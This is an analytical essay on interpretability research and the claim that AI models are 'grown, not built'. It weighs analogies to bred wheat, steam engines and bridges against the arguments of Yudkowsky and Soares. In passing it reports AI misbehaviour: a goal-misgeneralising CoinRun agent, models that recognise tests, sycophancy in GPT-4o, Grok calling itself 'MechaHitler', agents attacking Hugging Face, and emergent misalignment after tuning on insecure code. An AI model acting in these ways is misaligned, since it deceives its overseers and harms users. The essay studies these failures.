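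Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of these stood for something related to the fact.

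These studies give good reason to think that neurons in large language models are much easier to read than researchers believed in 2023. They are weaker evidence that models are "already clean", because they mostly describe neurons one at a time, and a model's behaviour depends on thousands of them acting together. Nanda's example, reported by Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata says he expects "deception" to be a rough label for many smaller mechanisms, and thinks researchers may have to map the whole network to understand them. He calls this highly speculative, but hopes that each neuron people understand will make its neighbours easier to understand.

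### Limits of tools and limits in principle

Some of the obstacles are limits of particular tools. Better methods could reduce the variation that an autoencoder misses, the gaps in what circuit tracing explains about attention, and the hours that people spend on each graph. AI agents already do much of the work of describing neurons. It is less clear whether better tools would resolve Chris Olah's worry. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that a large part of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If the missing features are just very rare, more computation would find more of them, but perhaps never at an affordable price.

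In October 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he doubted, for fundamental reasons, that people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, although he expected them to find some interesting clues (Xataka, *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo*). He put more hope in systems that reach their answers through steps people can interpret.

Lillicrap and Kording give one such reason, arguing that much of what a network has learned has no compact description. Cammarata's results are compatible with this argument, because each part of something can be clear even when the whole has no short summary, as in a telephone directory. If large models are like that, people may be able to look up any part they need without ever understanding the whole the way Nanda and colleagues understood a network that adds. The results do count against the more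 pessimistic idea that the parts make no sense.

A guarantee about a model's behaviour is harder to get than an explanation of one answer, because it has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of networks built with ReLU, such as whether any permitted input can produce a forbidden output, is NP-complete. No known method can therefore do it quickly in every case, even with complete knowledge of the weights, though a particular network may be easier. Katz and colleagues checked several properties of networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions, but each network had only 300 neurons, about a thousandth as many as GPT-2 XL, which is itself small by current standards.

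## From 2025: The claim that AI is grown and not built

Because people can explain only parts of a large model, many describe it as grown rather than built. The saying comes from Chris Olah, and Amodei repeated it in an April 2025 essay that compared training to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria. A gardener chooses the species, the water, the sunlight and perhaps a trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will grow, but nobody can predict its exact shape. Developers likewise set the conditions of training, and the model's mechanisms "emerge organically" from them. The same month, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg made a similar comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). He said people can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how the plant works.

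That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which uses the comparison in arguing against building advanced AI at all. The first of the book's three parts gives their basic case that AI is dangerous, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. The second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and in their online *Resources for Chapter 2* they warn that AIs break many assumptions people make about human inventions. On the Clearer Thinking podcast in October, Soares called this the most basic argument for expecting disaster. In his view, developers are creating "AIs that do things nobody asked for and nobody wanted".

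Trott thinks "grow" suits the purpose because plants grow and people also grow plants, so the word leaves room for human involvement. AI differs in this way from dark matter, which people also understand poorly but didn't make. But he complains that the metaphor leaves out what people fail to understand and why. He prefers to say literally that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but don't always know why it ends up doing other things or how it does them.

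He illustrates this with an imaginary machine of cogs and levers that people train to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes. To everyone's surprise, it also learns to drive. Its makers can see every cog but do not know which ones make it reverse.

Trott's literal version is clearer than the metaphor, but it slightly overstates what the engineers understand. They often don't know how a model does even what they trained it to do. The small network was trained only to add numbers, and nobody knew how it did so until Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered it.

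### The argument in four steps

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people who fear AI offer no standard argument for others to answer. The slogan about growing has this fault, because it runs several claims together. Separated, they look like this:

1. Nobody specified the mechanism by which a large AI model works.
2. Nobody can fully explain that mechanism.
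3. So nobody designed the model.
4. So its makers cannot rely on it to have the goals they intended.

This is a reconstruction, and the people who made the slogan famous are more careful. Amodei wrote that a model's internal mechanisms are not "directly designed", which is a claim about the mechanisms, not the whole model. According to IT Brief Australia, Yudkowsky holds that people craft the technology that grows the AI, so he accepts that they design the process. Popular versions tend to drop the distinction between the process people design and the mechanisms it produces.

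They also want different things. Amodei wanted developers to hurry up with interpretability, while Yudkowsky and Soares want them to stop.

### Whether anyone specified the mechanism

The claim is true of the weights. It needs some qualification for the rest of the network, because people specify more of a model than a gardener does of a plant. Engineers decide that a transformer will have attention heads and what kind of calculation each head can perform, while a gardener doesn't decide that a tomato plant will have leaves.

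But engineers can specify a part exactly without knowing why it helps. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of SwiGLU, a type of gated layer. It came out of a kind of blind testing, and the paper that introduced it jokingly credited its success to "divine benevolence" and offered no other explanation. People had specified SwiGLU in full, so training is not the only source of ignorance about these systems.

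### Whether anyone can explain it

Hardly any researchers claim that people can fully explain a large model, but the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, the firm told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of explaining these models. Neel Nanda responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Yann LeCun, then head of Meta's AI research, and the programmer John Carmack had signed the statement. Carmack later called it clearly incorrect and said he hadn't proofread it.

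Part of the disagreement is about wording. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some engineers take the claim that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI to mean that nobody knows how to train one, and are indignant because they do know how.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast neural networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the entire meaning of any number in it and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that research on neural networks has reached less than a thousandth of that level of understanding, though they admit they did not calculate the figure. Goodfire's later work on neurons makes the estimate look too low to some readers, but a label for a neuron falls far short of its entire meaning.

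Their favourite success involves Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had the common fault of answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, identified the parts of the network that were most active when the model wrote the word "bigger", and checked what had activated them before. Some of these parts had responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001, to dates or to Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded at the demonstration, but noted that anyone could easily have fixed the same fault in a five-line program.

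Amodei called such ignorance essentially unprecedented. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, disagreed with that description in October 2026. He pointed out that people knew for a long time that steam engines worked before they knew how, and that the attempt to find out gave rise to thermodynamics.

The steam engine and the language model were both invented before their theory, but developers of language models lack something more basic than Thomas Newcomen did. They have no account of what the parts of their own machine do. Newcomen, who had a steam engine pumping water from a mine by 1712, could explain what each valve was for. Cold water condensed the steam in the cylinder, and air pressure pushed the piston down. He lacked a theory of heat, so he couldn't calculate how much work he could hope to get from a given amount of coal.

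In a footnote, Amodei lists other precedents, including economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain, all of which people understand in principle but not in detail. Thompson's tone circuit and the crops that farmers have bred for thousands of years are closer precedents because people made them on purpose and for use, which is not true of snowflakes. A poorly understood artefact that can write software and hold a conversation has no precedent.

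Ball thinks the metaphor may help researchers explain a network if they ask how each part grew. He imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and parts for racing bicycles. The list seems random until someone notices that Italy produces everything on it. He also points out that researchers have perfect information about what happens inside a network, which biologists never have about an organism.

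The arguments in this dispute don't depend on AI being permanently impossible to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably" on their website to the question of whether intelligence is understandable in principle. They disagree with Amodei about how long understanding it will take. In 2025, he was willing to bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models within five to ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that the field had come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way it needed to go. Their range is so wide mostly because nobody knows how to measure the field's progress.

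### Whether the makers' choices amount to design

CounterPunch's *Why AI Doesn't Think, Cannot Reason, Isn't Intelligent* (2026) takes the opposing view, that AI is "wholly produced by humans". The column gives the example of someone who aims a car at a cliff, puts a stone on the accelerator and selects "drive". The car goes over the edge with nobody in it, but it did not drive itself there. The column argues that a person who starts a 300-step algorithm has likewise produced whatever comes out.

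The car example shows how someone can cause something from a distance, but it is a poor example of training because the person with the stone knows where the car will go. The column's author reports that the many-step programs he has written did what he coded them to do. That is true of steps someone wrote, but nobody wrote the weights of a language model.

But developers can admit that training sets the weights and still call the result their design. A steelmaker does not place the crystals in a blade, but he still designs its hardness by choosing the alloy, controlling how it is heated and cooled, and testing the result. The Olmo team likewise chose its data to get a model that was good at mathematics and code, and it got one. Developers also throw away results they dislike, as OpenAI did with the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On this view, people design a model's intended abilities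 just as they design the hardness of steel, and the model's faults are design faults. According to Todd's *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, LeCun takes a similar position and considers making AI follow instructions and uphold human values an engineering challenge like any other.

The inference that nobody designed the model fails. The conclusion only repeats the first premise if the word "designed" refers to the mechanism, and it is false if the word refers to the process.

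The inference also doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues explained in great detail how their network did addition, but nobody had specified that method. Engineers specified every cable and girder of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington state, but they did not foresee how its deck would move in the wind. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour set the deck twisting until it fell into the water.

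The comparison with steel has a weakness too. Metallurgists can predict fairly well how a different cooling rate will change the blade, and usually explain why, but OpenAI could not predict that a reward based on users' ratings would help make GPT-4o sycophantic.

In *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December, Ruby (2026) places AI between the natural and the built. Ruby counts as technology anything that people have designed or shaped to suit their needs, which includes irrigation canals and dogs but not rivers and wolves. People assemble a car from parts, and an engineer could explain why each part is there. But people got wheat and horses by shaping what already existed, and Ruby puts AI in this second group.

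Modern wheat supports the comparison, because breeders produced the short plants they wanted decades before anyone knew how the genes responsible worked. Fertiliser made the ears of older varieties so heavy that the tall plants fell over. In the 1950s and 1960s, Norman Borlaug and other breeders therefore crossed them with a short Japanese variety and kept the short offspring that yielded well. Geneticists showed in 1999 that the genes make the plant less sensitive to a growth hormone.

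Unlike breeders, however, who start with a plant that already works, developers start with random numbers. A language model's closest equivalent to a wild ancestor is the human writing it learns from.

| | Who set the aim | Who specified the mechanism | Whether people can explain it | How well people can predict its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern bridge | Engineers and their clients | Engineers, part by part | Almost entirely | Very well, under the conditions they considered |
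| Early steam engine | Builders and mine owners | Builders, part by part | The parts at once, the theory of heat more than a century later | Well from experience, but not its best possible efficiency |
| Short-stalked wheat | Breeders | Nobody. Breeders chose among inherited differences | In part, decades later | Well for height and yield on similar land |
| Thompson's tone circuit | Thompson | Nobody. A search set the 1,800 bits | In part, but not how it timed a pulse | Well at familiar temperatures on the original patch of chip |
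| Language model | Developers | Nobody. Training set the weights | Some parts and some single answers | Well for average error and familiar tests, poorly for rare or new situations |

People set the aim in every row. The language model is most like the wheat and the circuit, but it can do far more than either, which makes it harder to predict. A breeder can learn most of what a farmer needs to know about a new wheat by trying it on a few kinds of soil for a few seasons. The blogger segyges observes that nobody can tell from a network's training code what poem it will write when asked for one, or what it will do instead; people find out by trying it.

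### Whether makers can rely on its goals

Nobody specified how a dog's brain works, yet people leave dogs alone with their families. So a system's goals can be fairly reliable even if the people who shaped it didn't specify how it works, and the argument needs another premise to reach its conclusion.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* supplies a premise that would suffice. It argues that training on outward behaviour is an extremely imprecise way to specify goals, because many different goals fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent is a clear example, since going right and going for the coin earned the same reward. But the premise shows only that a model could have the wrong goal, not how often this happens or how bad the wrong goal would be. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels greatly reduced the problem.

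The CoinRun agent ran past the coin, and we can see that it did so without deciding whether it thinks. Some critics therefore miss the point when they deny that there is anything to worry about because, as Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator* (2025) claims, text generators cannot think.

The word "grown" fits both sides' views, because things grow with and without supervision. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favours reproduction but produced people who use contraception. In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that animal breeding is the better analogy, because developers shape training deliberately. He thought humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely be friendly and correctable across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of the friendly ones kept running the breeding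 programme, he thought it might fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

Breeders can also predict their results without knowing any genes. For a single trait, they use:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, *h*² is the share of such differences that passes to the offspring, and *R* is the resulting change in the average. If a field of wheat averages 120 centimetres in height, the chosen plants average 100 and *h*² is 0.6, the next generation should be about 12 centimetres shorter. Breeders estimate *h*² from earlier generations, much as OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from earlier models.

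The formula covers only the trait being selected, but selecting for it may change other traits too. The genes that shortened wheat also shortened its first shoot, so farmers cannot sow the seed as deep in dry soil. OpenAI may have had a similar problem with GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence.

Selection is harder with AI models than with dogs or wheat for two reasons. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which a dog at a trial does not. A new model may also have abilities that no earlier model had, including some that nobody has selected against, whereas a puppy is about as capable as its grandparents were.

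The evidence from 2026 fits breeding better than natural selection, as long as developers can measure what they want. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced all ten failures they were given. Where nobody has a good measure, Soares's pessimism is easier to share. Todd is right that no major AI company can guarantee that its systems will behave as intended, but people rely on dogs, medicines and each other without guarantees. How much assurance they need depends on how much harm a failure would do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the first serious failure of a superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their argument depends much more on that expectation, which needs a separate defence, than on the word "grown".

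Even a complete explanation would not automatically give developers control, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out.

### Whether "it emerged" excuses the maker

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to call itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think it matters whether its builders had told it to behave like that or had caused the behaviour by accident while pushing the model in some other direction, and they consider each bad in a different way. They also accept that both can contribute. Both seem to have done so here. xAI blamed an update that had restored old instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. A person had written that instruction, but apparently nobody had foreseen how the model would respond to it.

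The philosopher Andreas Matthias had described the general problem in 2004. He held that people can be responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, meaning that they know the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave, and an operator who ignores the manual takes over the responsibility. But a machine that learns keeps changing its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither maker nor operator can predict it. One of his examples was a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive stranded. Two decades before the claim that AI is grown, he used a similar metaphor, saying that programmers were turning from coders into creators of "software organisms". He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap",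 in which nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm.

Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini replied in 2006 that people can be held liable without this kind of control. The law already makes people pay for harm they neither intended nor could have predicted in detail. In many countries, the owner of a dog has to compensate the person it bites, even if it had never bitten anyone before. Deborah Johnson, who works on the ethics of technology, added in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices about what to release and who will answer for it, not on how complex the technology is.

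The replies are more convincing than the original argument, because Matthias ties control to predicting what a system will do and overlooks the decisions people make about running it. People at OpenAI chose to run the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and decided how to isolate them and how closely to watch them, even though nobody there could have predicted each message the agents exchanged before the attack. A slightly altered version of CounterPunch's car example makes the same point. Someone who puts a stone on the accelerator without knowing where the car will go has less of an excuse than someone who has checked that the road is empty.

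Part of the gap remains, because a rule that makes the company pay doesn't show that anybody deserves blame, and a careful developer may still meet a failure that no reasonable test would have found. How often that happens depends on what people already know. In 2024, a developer who tuned a model on insecure code could honestly have said that nobody expected it to start recommending that humans be enslaved. That excuse has been much harder to accept since Betley and colleagues published their experiment in February 2025.
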